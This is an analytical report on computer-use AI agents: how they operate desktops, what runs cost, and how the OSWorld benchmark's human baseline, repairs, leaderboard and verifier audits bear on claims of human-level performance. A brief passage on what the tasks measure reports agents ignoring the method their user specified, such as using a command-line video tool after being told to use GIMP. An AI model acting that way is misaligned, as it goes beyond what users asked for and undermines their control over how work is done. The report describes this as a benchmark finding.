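# Computer-use agents: how close they come to human proficiency, what they cost, and what a larger budget buys

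## How a model operates a computer and how the result is scored

A computer-use agent is an AI model, with some software around it, that carries out tasks by operating a computer. It may use a graphical interface (windows, menus and buttons, operated by mouse and keyboard), a command line (typed text commands), or both. Such agents are appealing because one that can work through a graphical interface can operate most of the programs people use, without anyone having to build a special connection to each.

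Computer-use agents have improved quickly. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 369 everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, and the best model completed about 12% of them. By September 2026, according to *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), agents had passed human performance on many standard tests, and speed and cost were now the main barrier to using them. Both claims depend on details that a headline score leaves out: what the agent may do, what counts as success, who pays for the computation, and which humans the agent is compared with.

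### The loop

The model receives a task in plain language and a view of the computer, usually a screenshot. It produces some reasoning and then an action, such as a click at a given pixel. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns a new view. This cycle is called a step, and it repeats until the model stops requesting actions or reaches a limit.

Xie and colleagues describe this formally as a partially observable Markov decision process. The machine's full state includes every file, setting and open window, but the model gets only an observation of it. Each action moves the machine to a new state, which produces the next observation. Besides mouse and keyboard actions, their agents can use WAIT, DONE, and FAIL, which declares a task impossible.

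The software surrounding the model is called the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the loop, the tools, context management and guardrails in it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes the harness as acting as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". The same model can do better or worse in a different harness, so a score reflects both the model and the harness.

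Suppose a model is given this invented task: "Export sales.xlsx, on the desktop, as a PDF named report.pdf in the Documents folder." The steps on the screen might be as follows.

1. The harness sends the instruction. The model has no view of the desktop yet, so it requests a screenshot.
2. The screenshot shows the file's icon near the top left. The model returns a double-click at those coordinates, and the harness performs it and captures the screen again.
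3. The spreadsheet is now open. The model returns a click on the toolbar's PDF button, and a save dialog appears.
4. The model returns several actions together: select the suggested file name, type the new path and name, press Enter, take a screenshot.
5. The dialog has gone and no error shows. The model replies with a sentence and no action, and the loop ends.

Step 4 is an example of batching, in which one step holds several actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for its Claude models, says the harness should run a batch in order and stop at the first failure, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. Batching also makes step counts differ from action counts. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that the model of that name averaged 218.9 steps and 248.2 actions per task on a test of long office workflows.

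The step budget is the most steps an agent may take before the harness stops it. Xie and colleagues set it at 15, which would be far too few for the 2026 successor to their test, where Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318.4 steps per task (*OSWorld 2.0*, 2026). Some evaluators limit time instead of steps, or limit both.

### The same task by typed commands

An agent with a command line could do the export in one line:

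`soffice --headless --convert-to pdf --outdir ~/Documents ~/Desktop/sales.xlsx && mv ~/Documents/sales.pdf ~/Documents/report.pdf`

The observation is a line or two of text. The agent might take a second step to list the folder and confirm that the file exists, and then it is done. The difference becomes large with a hundred spreadsheets, because one short script handles them all, while the clicking agent must repeat its loop for each file. OpenAI recommends letting the model write and run code where a workflow needs loops or conditions, and expects this to be faster and use fewer tokens on longer jobs.

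Early models also did better when they could work in text. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o received a screenshot and a text description of the screen's elements. It completed 41.67% of the operating-system tasks, many of which suit a terminal, and 6.16% of the office tasks.

But plenty of software has no useful command line, and after running a conversion command, an agent still has to look at the page to see whether the last column has run off the edge. Many agents therefore use both the command line and the screen. Anthropic's example code declares a command-line tool and a text editor alongside the screen tool, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a hybrid agent that clicks and types on the desktop while running shell commands in the same virtual machine. That agent's results are not directly comparable with those of agents confined to the mouse and keyboard, even on identical tasks.

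### Strict completion and partial score

A verifier is the program or model that checks whether a task was done. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions, most of which inspect the state of the machine after the run. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks whether any remain in the browser's cookie store. An agent that types commands therefore gets the same credit as one that clicks. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible by design, and the agent gets credit on those for declaring failure. Other tests use a language model as the judge, which can handle less precisely defined tasks but can also misjudge them.

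Longer tasks need several checks, and then there are two ways to add them up. Suppose the invented task grows: put a total under the sales figures, export the sheet as report.pdf, email the PDF to Dana, and move the original to an archive folder. The verifier makes five checks:

- the spreadsheet has the correct total;
- report.pdf is in the right folder;
- the PDF shows the total;
- Dana has an email with the PDF attached;
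- the original is in the archive.

The agent completes every step but exports the PDF before adding the total, so four checks pass and one fails. The run's partial score is 80%, but it scores 0 under strict completion, which requires every check to pass. An agent that made a mistake of this size on every task would never give Dana a usable report. It would average 80% on partial scoring and 0% under strict completion.

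The gap between strict and partial scores tends to widen as tasks get longer. If an agent passes each check 90% of the time, and the checks fail independently, it strictly completes 59% of five-check tasks but only 12% of twenty-check tasks. Its partial score is 90% on both. Real failures aren't independent, but the pattern is similar. On OSWorld 2.0, the *Qwen-CUA* model strictly completed 18.5% of tasks and had a partial score of 48.4%.

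Partial scores distinguish a near miss from a run that made no progress, and on hard tests they show improvement that strict completion would miss. Strict completion is closer to what matters to someone who wants to hand over a job and not look at it again. Readers who confuse the two can misread a result. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a November 2026 product page, lists 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 but labels it a partial score, so the figure does not mean that the model finishes nine tasks in ten.

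### The bill

Providers charge for model use by the token, a unit of text or image data. Each step is a separate call to the model, and in the simplest harness each call includes the instruction, the tool definitions, and every earlier screenshot and action. The provider processed most of this input a few seconds earlier, so it can reuse the cached results and charge much less for that part.

The bill for one attempt is therefore a sum over its steps:

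**cost = sum over all steps of (fresh input tokens × fresh price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price)**

*TurnCost* (2026) sets out this formula for coding agents, which run the same kind of loop. Averaging the result over all attempts, successful or not, gives the cost per task. Some providers set a separate price for storing new input in the cache, a little above the price of ordinary input, so *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) breaks down a bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5 into four categories.

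In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens for ordinary input, $5 for input written to the cache, $0.20 for input read from the cache, and $20 for output. Anthropic puts the tool definitions at about 4,500 tokens and a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800. This worked example assumes that the first call holds 5,000 tokens, the model writes 500 tokens at every step, and each screenshot takes 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000 tokens a step.

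Over 50 steps, the model writes 25,000 tokens, which cost $0.50. The input across all 50 calls totals 2.7 million tokens, which cost $10.80 at the ordinary price, bringing the total to $11.30. With caching, storing the 103,000 tokens that enter the history costs $0.52 and rereading them repeatedly costs another $0.52, so the total falls to $1.53.

| Steps | Input tokens over all steps | Bill without caching | Bill with caching |
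|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 285,000 | $1.29 | $0.37 |
| 50 | 2.7 million | $11.30 | $1.53 |
| 100 | 10.4 million | $42.60 | $4.05 |
| 318 | 102.4 million | $412.76 | $26.73 |

Doubling the steps from 50 to 100 nearly quadruples the total input, because each step resends the screenshots from all earlier steps. If the first call holds *F* tokens and each later step adds *d*, then *n* steps send a total of *nF* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. In long runs, the squared term accounts for most of that total. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives nearly the same sum for ordinary conversations, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth in coding agents.

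Even with caching, the cost of rereading the history grows with the square of the number of steps. Caching makes this repeated input twenty times cheaper for Opus 5.5, so the growth is hard to notice in short runs. Rereading old history accounts for about a third of the cached bill in the 50-step example and three quarters at 318 steps.

A harness can avoid the quadratic growth by limiting the length of the history. It can delete old screenshots, or have a model replace the earlier record with a summary, a method called compaction. Deleting one screenshot at every step forfeits the cache discount, because the cache only works while the beginning of the input stays identical. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) suggests keeping the latest three screenshots and deleting the older ones 25 at a time. For its newest models, including Opus 5.5, Anthropic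 now advises against such deletions and recommends compaction instead, because deleting an image invalidates the reasoning that the model produced after it. A well-built harness would probably stay well below the bottom row of the table, but it might lose something that the agent needs later.

Batching reduces the number of steps by putting several actions in each one. If the agent in the 50-step example put two actions in each step and wrote the same amount in total, it would take 25 steps and cost $0.99. Batching is less reliable, though, because if the first click misses, the second action still runs on a screen that the model has not checked. Anthropic therefore recommends batching for tasks such as filling in several fields of a form, and advises against it when the agent is exploring or recovering from an error.

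The choice of model can affect the cost more than any of this. The cached 50-step run would cost $5.13 on GPT-6 Astra and $0.05 on GPT-6 Luna at the standard rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a November 2026 price list. These figures assume equal token counts, which different models won't produce, and the cheaper model might not finish the task.

### Three ways to spend more

Someone who wants better results from a given model can pay for more reasoning at each step, more steps, or more attempts. All three increase inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model.

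Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-6 Astra lists five levels, from low to max. In the 50-step example, doubling the model's output from 500 to 1,000 tokens a step raises the bill with caching from $1.53 to $2.27 if the number of steps stays the same. But changing the effort level may also change the number of steps. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 56.0 steps at low effort and 32.5 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work.

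Extra steps let an agent check its work and recover from mistakes, but they are the most expensive steps of the run because each one includes all the history before it. Continuing from step 50 to step 100 adds $2.52, while starting over for another 50 steps costs $1.53.

Repeated attempts are therefore sometimes worthwhile. In Anthropic's tests of its Claude 4.6 models, medium and high effort converged on the same success rate once the agent could retry, so the extra thinking mostly improved success on the first try. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests reverse-engineering of software rather than desktop work. The model solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, where a task counts as solved if any of the four attempts worked. A user with four different results still has to work out which one is right,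 so the benefit of best-of-N (making N separate attempts and submitting the one judged best) depends on how accurately the attempts are judged.

### Three meanings of "human-level"

Most claims that agents have reached human level compare an agent's score with the average success rate of a group of human testers. On OSWorld that average is 72.36%, and the testers were computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the software before. An agent that passes this mark does about as well as a capable person who is new to the software and gets one attempt at the task.

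Matching experts is a harder standard. A bookkeeper who has used the same spreadsheet program for ten years would presumably beat those students and know which errors a client wouldn't accept. To test whether an agent is as good as the bookkeeper, someone has to give the same work to professionals rather than students, and judge their results and the agent's by the standards of the trade.

The remaining sense is economic, meaning equal output per dollar or per hour. Some efficiency claims are based on the number of actions instead, without accounting for money or time. In OpenAI's announcement, for example, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation credits Astra with effectively reaching "human parity" on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, because it used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

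By a rough estimate, an agent with exactly the students' success rate could cost less or more than a person, depending on how many steps it needs. The median OSWorld task took the students 112 seconds, which is about 93 cents of labour at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. The 15-step run in the table costs 37 cents, less than half as much, while the 50-step run costs $1.53, about 64% more. Neither run's cost includes the time someone spends finding out which tasks failed.

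## OSWorld: the desktop test where agents passed the human score

Much of the case that agents now use a computer about as well as people do rests on one test, OSWorld, and one human score, 72.36%. Agents now score well above that. But the human score comes from a particular group of students, who worked on an early version of the tasks that is no longer used to test agents.

### The tasks

Xie and colleagues built the test by hand. Nine computer science students, all co-authors, spent about 1,800 hours over three months collecting tasks from help forums, video tutorials and how-to sites, preparing the files, and writing the scripts that check the results. They also adapted 84 tasks from earlier tests. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in free programs: the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC video player, the VS Code editor, the GIMP image editor, and LibreOffice's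 word processor, spreadsheet and slide programs. Of the 369 tasks, 268 use one program and 101 use several.

Many tasks start partway through a user's work, with a file already open. One user has closed the slide panel in a presentation and can't get it back. Another wants every Saturday in a calendar shaded red. A third wants an upside-down video turned upright and saved under a new name.

Some of the scripts that check the machine's final state give partial credit, so an agent's OSWorld score can be slightly higher than the share of tasks it fully completed.

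### Where 72.36% comes from

The human score comes from computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the programs before. Xie and colleagues timed them and recorded whether each result was correct. Half the tasks took less than two minutes, but many took 15 minutes or more. OSWorld was noticeably harder for people than WebArena, an older test confined to websites. On 100 WebArena tasks, the same procedure gave a median time of 35 seconds and a success rate of 88%.

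The published human success rates suggest that each task got one scored attempt. On the 15 Thunderbird tasks, for example, the rate was 46.67%, or 7 of 15. The rates for all ten task categories convert to whole numbers in this way and add up to 267 of 369, or 72.36%. If so, the human score is the share of tasks that somebody from this group completed in one attempt. It doesn't measure how much the students differed, or how well the best of them would have done on the whole test.

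The score is also somewhat imprecise because each task was attempted only once. If the 369 attempts are treated as independent, the margin of error is roughly 4.6 percentage points either way, so a repeat of the study could plausibly have produced anything from 68% to 77%. The true uncertainty may be larger, because one student's attempts are not independent.

The students completed 85% of the tasks that took under a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes, and 50% of those that took longer. This pattern is partly circular, since a task counts as slow if the student got stuck on it. Their success rate also varied by program, from 81% on slides to 62% on spreadsheets and 47% on email, though there were only 15 email tasks.

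In a review of OSWorld, the research group Epoch AI points out that the paper doesn't analyze why the students failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Epoch guesses that some instructions were ambiguous, some tasks were broken, and some students lacked the motivation to push through the hard ones. It also suspects that students spent much of their time on slow tasks learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. Xie and colleagues do note that people often made careless mistakes in repetitive work, such as copying and batch-editing cells, and struggled with some command-line tasks that were easy for agents.

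The human score of 72.36% is an average over tasks for computer science students using programs that were new to them. It doesn't measure the average adult, who would presumably have more trouble with the command-line tasks, or the average user of these programs, who already knows them. "Average person" is tolerable shorthand for the baseline only if readers know who was tested.

### The July 2025 repair

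By mid-2025, websites used in the test had changed, some had started blocking agents, and companies were running their own modified copies of the test. The University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, on 28 July 2025. In XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the group says about ten people spent roughly two months working through more than 300 reported problems.

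Many of the problems were scripts that rejected good work. One task was to join two data files, and the instruction didn't specify what to do with the second file's header row, so the repaired script accepts any sensible answer. Agents had also completed some tasks that the designers had marked as impossible, for instance by installing an extension to VS Code. Other problems were in the setup. One task requires the cursor to be on a certain line of a document, and the setup program moved it there by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor was still loading, the keystrokes had no effect and the agent started in the wrong place.

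That last fault was worse on slow machines, which is partly why the group also moved the test to Amazon's cloud service. Testers had been running it on their own computers, and XLANG Lab admits that their speed could affect the score. The new setup runs up to 50 virtual machines at once and cuts a full evaluation from more than ten hours to under one. The group also began running other people's agents itself and publishing the results as verified. Trusted institutions can instead submit records of their own runs.

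XLANG Lab and Epoch AI give somewhat conflicting accounts of how much the tasks changed. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checking scripts and reworded instructions only when it had to. Epoch AI reports that the July release updated most of the instructions, and that about 10% of them had changed again by the time of its review.

The repairs may have made the test easier for agents. Many of the problem reports came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, and a company has more reason to report a task that its agent failed unfairly than one that it passed unfairly. However, the limited evidence does not point to a large jump in scores. With a budget of 50 steps, OpenAI's original computer-use model scored 32.6% on the old version, and a closely related OpenAI model scored 31.3% on the repaired version.

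XLANG Lab kept the human baseline of about 72% from the original study instead of measuring it again on the repaired tasks. Comparisons since then have therefore used agents' scores on the repaired tasks and students' scores on the unrepaired ones, which probably favors the agents.

The students failed 102 tasks. If the repairs had turned 30 of those failures into passes, the students' score would be 80%, and an agent at 73% or 75% would still be behind them. The repairs would have to turn 50 failures into passes for the students to reach 86%, about where the best single models stood in August 2026. That seems unlikely, because many of the repairs dealt with websites that changed after the students' attempts, or with solutions that only agents had tried. The carried-over baseline is therefore a serious problem for claims of a narrow win, but much less of a problem for the recent scores.

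### From 12% to 90%

The best early result, 12.24% in April 2024, came from GPT-4 reading a text description of the elements on the screen. No model that worked from screenshots alone scored above 5.8%. The most common error was a misplaced click, which Xie and colleagues found in more than 75% of 550 sampled failures, often after the model had written a good plan.

The table shows later results from two collections. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* is a copy of the official verified results up to 7 August 2026. Steel.dev mainly gathers scores that companies reported for their own systems, along with the settings used. In the table, an "agent framework" is software that organises one or more models into a workflow, usually with a way to run code directly.

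| Date | System | Score | Settings | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.24% | 15 steps, text description of the screen, original OSWorld | Xie and colleagues |
| Jul 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 50 steps | official |
| Aug 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | agent framework, 150 steps, runs code | official |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 100 steps, average of four runs | Anthropic |
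| Oct 2025 | OSAgent | 76.3% | trained on OSWorld's virtual machines | TheAGI Company |
| Dec 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | agent framework, 100 steps, runs code, best of ten attempts | official |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | single model | Anthropic |
| Feb 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | agent framework, 100 steps, runs code | official |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | single model, screenshots | OpenAI |
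| Apr 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | single model, 100 steps, average of two runs | official |
| Jul 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | 90.2% | agent framework, 100 steps, runs code | official |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | single model, 100 steps | official |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | single model | Alibaba |

Some of the rise comes from larger step budgets. In official runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50, and 62.9% with 100. Its 100-step score in autumn 2025 was within ten points of the students' score, but it would have been about thirty points short under the 15-step limit used in 2024. More steps don't always help, since the older Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50.

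When did agents pass the students? The answers range over six months, from October 2025 to April 2026.

If every published score counts, agents first passed the human score on 23 October 2025, when TheAGI Company reported 76.26% for its OSAgent. This result is weak evidence because the company trained the system in OSWorld's own virtual machines, which may have made it better at the test than at using computers in general, and because the score does not appear among the official results that Yutori copied.

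The earliest official result above the human score of 72.36% is Agent S3's 72.6%, dated 11 December 2025. Agent S3 needed ten attempts at each task, from which it chose one. With a single attempt, the same framework running Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0%. The students apparently had one attempt each, so it is hard to call the ten-attempt result a like-for-like win, though a buyer may be happy to pay for ten attempts.

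Two single-attempt results passed the human score in February 2026. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, which could run code as a separate kind of action, got an official 74.5%. The first official results above the human score for single models working through the screen came on 20 April 2026. Kimi K2.6, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 73.1%, and Holo3, H Company's specialist computer-use model, averaged 80.4%.

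The April 2026 crossing best matches what the students did, and Holo3's score is also the first official one from a single model to land above the margin of error around theirs. (OpenAPA, an agent framework, had done so three days earlier with 78.3%.) Most of the earlier crossings were tiny. The difference between 72.6% and the students' 72.36%, for example, is less than one task. Differences this small also depend on which tasks are counted, because Xie and colleagues let testers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. On the remaining 361 tasks, the students' score could be from 71.7% to 74.0%, depending on how many of those eight they had passed.

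A model's score can also depend on who runs the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the official run of March 2026, just under the students' score. Anthropic later tested the same model on a revised harness, with a repaired zoom tool and a different limit on tokens per turn, and Steel.dev lists the result as 78.5%. That six-point gap from testing conditions is larger than most of the margins by which agents first passed the human score. But company scores aren't always higher. Anthropic reported an average of 85.0% over five runs for Claude Fable 5, and the official run gave 86.0%.

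By the summer of 2026, these distinctions no longer affected whether agents passed the human score. Several companies had single models that scored above 80%, and in September Xiaomi reported 82.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights anyone can download.

### What the tasks measure

How informative a high score is depends on the tasks. Epoch AI wrote its review of OSWorld when the best scores were near 70%. One author inspected and classified every task, and another checked a random sample. In a July 2025 post, XLANG Lab had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses the review found.

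Most of the tasks are short. Epoch AI, using another group's count of the fewest clicks, keystrokes and text entries each task needs, reports a median of six actions. One six-action task is to fill the background of an image with green while leaving the object in front alone. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50. Marking a stack of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet takes 104. An agent that matches the students on OSWorld has therefore matched them on chores that take a person a few minutes, and it could still lose track of a job that lasts an afternoon. XLANG Lab said it had avoided long tasks and ones that need deep professional expertise because it lacked the time and resources. It promised a successor, which came out in June 2026 as OSWorld 2.0.

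Epoch AI's analysis also suggests that OSWorld only partly tests skill with a graphical interface. It found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window for typing commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python scripts. For example, a model can write a few lines of code to fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with the values above them, and barely touch the spreadsheet program.

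This matters for the comparison because two very different agents can have the same average. An agent that passed all of this 45% and only half of everything else would score 72.5%, slightly above the students, while being quite poor with a mouse. The recent scores are harder to explain this way. Even if Claude Fable 5 passed every task it could script, a score of 86.0% would mean that it also passed about three quarters of the tasks that really need the graphical interface.

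The official results separate systems that have a dedicated tool for running code from those that don't. But a model with only a mouse and keyboard can still run code by opening a terminal and typing into it. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4, which had no code tool, installing Python packages for handling spreadsheets.

The benchmark's designers meant it to include the command line, and a script is as good as clicking for a user who wants a spreadsheet filled in. Success through scripts is less reassuring for someone who wants to run an agent on an old hospital booking system that nobody can script. Xie and colleagues also noticed agents using commands when the user had specified another method. One agent was told to use GIMP to cut two seconds out of a video but used a command-line video tool instead. Some of the repaired instructions now explicitly require the agent to use a program's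 built-in features.

Epoch AI was surprised by how often the hardest part of an OSWorld task was working out what the instruction meant. In one task, the user wants the first text box on a slide aligned to the right. This could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on two of the slides the "first text box" is part of a group. The two reviewers disagreed about whether a person could reasonably be expected to guess the intended answer. They also found that the more someone knew about making slides, code or images, the less ambiguous the instructions seemed.

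Because of that pattern, ambiguity probably lowered the students' scores more than it would have lowered experienced users' scores. Some of the agents' lead over the students may come from guessing better what the task writer meant. Guessing well is useful in an assistant, but it is a different skill from operating a computer, and a model could also learn these task writers' habits from the public task files. To address the ambiguity, XLANG Lab added detail to some instructions and accepted several answers to others, but Epoch still found many ambiguous instructions afterwards.

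About 10% of the tasks had serious errors even after the repair. In one, the answer key gives an average price of 24.93, where Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another, the agent must find rental cars for the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the script requires a noon pickup time that isn't in the instruction. Scripts can also be too lenient. In one task, the user wants to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet displayed at 260%, and the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

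If all of the errors rejected correct work, a perfect agent would score about 90%, which is roughly what Intelligence Indeed Agent scored (90.2%). The real ceiling is uncertain because some errors accept incorrect work and the maintainers keep fixing tasks, but score differences between the top systems are probably weak evidence of which is better at using a computer. Faulty tasks do not obviously favour agents over people, except where the maintainers have fixed them since the students' attempts.

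Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites. One is to find the cheapest New York hotel for the coming weekend on TripAdvisor. Its script looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. Websites also block bots with tests that a student in 2024 would have met less often. XLANG Lab acknowledged these problems and replaced some sites, routed traffic through other addresses, and marked the tasks most likely to change. As a result, a score from March and a score from August come from slightly different tests, and neither test matches the one the students took. These changes could make the agents look better or worse.

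Another objection is that OSWorld uses Linux, which few people use at work. Epoch AI suspects that this lowers the scores, if anything, since agents trained mainly on Windows and Microsoft Office would be better in those programs than OSWorld shows. It thinks much of the rise in scores reflects real improvement in computer use, although the difference between any two scores is hard to interpret. That seems about right. As of August 2026, there is good evidence that agents match capable novices on short desktop chores, though the evidence was weak when the first systems passed the human score.

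### The AI 2027 forecasts

Forecasters also used OSWorld to predict agents' progress. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described how AI might develop through the end of 2027. In a footnote quoted in the blog post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, it forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. For comparison, it gave 38% for Operator, OpenAI's agent at the time, and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert.

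The forecast came true roughly two to five months late, depending on which result counts and what "mid-2025" means. At the start of August 2025, the best official result was CoACT-1's 60.8%, most of the way from 38% to 65%. The best single model had 43.9%, less than a quarter of the way. Agent S3 passed 65% in early October, scoring 69.9% with ten attempts per task. Claude Opus 4.5 passed it as a single model in late November, scoring 66.3% in Anthropic's own test.

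AI 2027 also predicted that agents would reach 80% inside the companies in December 2025 and in public by April 2026. Outsiders can't check the first date. The public forecast was accurate, at least for a specialised model, since Holo3's 80.4% is dated 20 April. All these comparisons are slightly mismatched, because AI 2027 came out before the July 2025 repair and forecast scores on the original OSWorld.

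Progress on OSWorld kept closer to the AI 2027 scenario than it did elsewhere. AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that its quantitative measures as a whole had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace.

By contrast, 421 surveyed forecasters guessed too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median prediction for the end of 2025 as 60%, up from a starting score of 24.5%. Epoch first recorded the outcome as 66.3%, the same as Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.5, and later revised it to 72.6%, the same as the official score for Agent S3 with ten attempts. The revision moved the year-end result from six points below the students' score to just above it.

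## Audits of computer-use scores

Epoch AI's review of OSWorld found that some of the benchmark's verifiers reject good work and others accept bad work. Other researchers have since replayed agents' runs to check the verifiers' verdicts, or tested the same models on new tasks to see whether they score as well.

### Failures that were really successes

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had really failed in 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Of these runs, 57 came from OSWorld and the rest from WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images), WorkArena (office workflows in the business software ServiceNow) and AssistantBench (questions to answer from the open web).

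Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every run based on its screenshots, reasoning and actions. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' answers.

According to the final labels, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the verifier rejected a task that the agent had completed. For example, one WebArena agent was marked as failing even though it correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. In the other seven cases (4.7%), the task was broken. An AssistantBench agent looking for somewhere to eat ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

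The error rate varied a lot between benchmarks, with 17.5% of verdicts wrong on OSWorld (10 of 57) and none wrong on WorkArena (0 of 24). These samples are small, and OSWorld's true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 29%. The labels also depend on judgment. On the 104 shared runs, which were harder to label than average, one AI model marked 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one human group marked 20.2% wrong.

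### Passes that nobody checked

The 15.3% is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean that scores are 15 points too low. It also can't show whether scores are too low overall, because the sample contained only runs scored as failures and so couldn't include any that passed by mistake. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the audit of passes to others.

The missing check for false passes matters most for strong agents. On OSWorld, 14% of the audited failures were correct work that the verifier had rejected. If that rate holds for an agent that scores 50%, its real success rate is 57%, provided that all its passes are genuine. False passes would cancel this 7-point correction if they made up 14% of the agent's passes. For an agent that scores 86%, the correction adds only 2 points, and a false-pass rate of 2.3% would cancel it.

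But the 14% is probably too low for an agent that good. An agent that made no mistakes would fail only where the task or verifier was faulty, so all of its recorded failures would be wrong.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on errors in both directions. Their system, *OpenComputer*, generates desktop tasks along with code to check them. They had people grade 120 completed runs and compared the results with two automatic graders. The checking code agreed with the people on 113 runs, and an AI judge working from screenshots agreed on 95. The AI judge could miss small errors with large consequences that code reading the file catches, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

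But checking code can also be faulty. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues traced 76 disagreements to faults in their own checkers, and an automatic repair process fixed 68 of them. They also left out 17 tasks that code could not fully verify, such as ones where an arrow in a diagram has to connect the right boxes. A benchmark built this way gives fairly trustworthy verdicts but leaves out some work that people judge by eye.

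### Grading the steps along the way

Even a correct verdict doesn't show which parts of a task an agent completed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 new tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on the ones before it. One task is to prepare a quarterly business review consisting of a spreadsheet with totals and a chart, a report with a table of contents, and a slide presentation that reuses the chart. A verifier that checks only for the finished presentation would give zero both to an agent that never opens the spreadsheet program and to one that fails at the last few slides.

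People labelled every step of a set of recorded runs with the subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took 5 to 20 hours per task and produced more than 67,000 labels. Wang and colleagues used the labels to pick an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded the new runs.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal on 75.7% of the tasks, compared with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld. These tasks require 3.45 programs on average, compared with 1.34 for OSWorld's, and allow 250 steps instead of 100. Because the tasks differ, the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much OSWorld's verifiers overlook. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%, but each model had only one run, so the margin of error is nearly 5 points either way and the ranking of the top models is unreliable.

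The subgoal results show differences that the overall score misses. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 93.2% of feasible subgoals but only 74.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks but only 86.7% of feasible subgoals. Luna therefore mostly came close to finishing the tasks it failed, while Opus 4.8 failed less often but left more undone when it did. Someone who plans to check and finish the work might prefer Luna, which also cost $0.51 per task, compared with $5.60 for Opus 4.8.

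One reason for caution is that the judge is an OpenAI model, and the three OpenAI models have the highest subgoal rates. Wang and colleagues play down the risk of favouritism because the judge's scores put it below four Claude models on completed tasks. This is more reassuring about the overall scores than about the subgoal rates.

The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, nearly as often as an independent human reviewer (95.6%). But a task counts as complete only if the judge passes every feasible subgoal, so a single error can change the result. If errors were independent, about 42% of nine-subgoal tasks would contain at least one. Errors presumably cluster in confusing tasks, so the actual share is probably lower.

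The labels also show wasted effort. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed all the subgoals but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the task. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each impossible subgoal, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. These averages are less reliable than the completion scores because the judge was much worse than people at recognising impossible subgoals.

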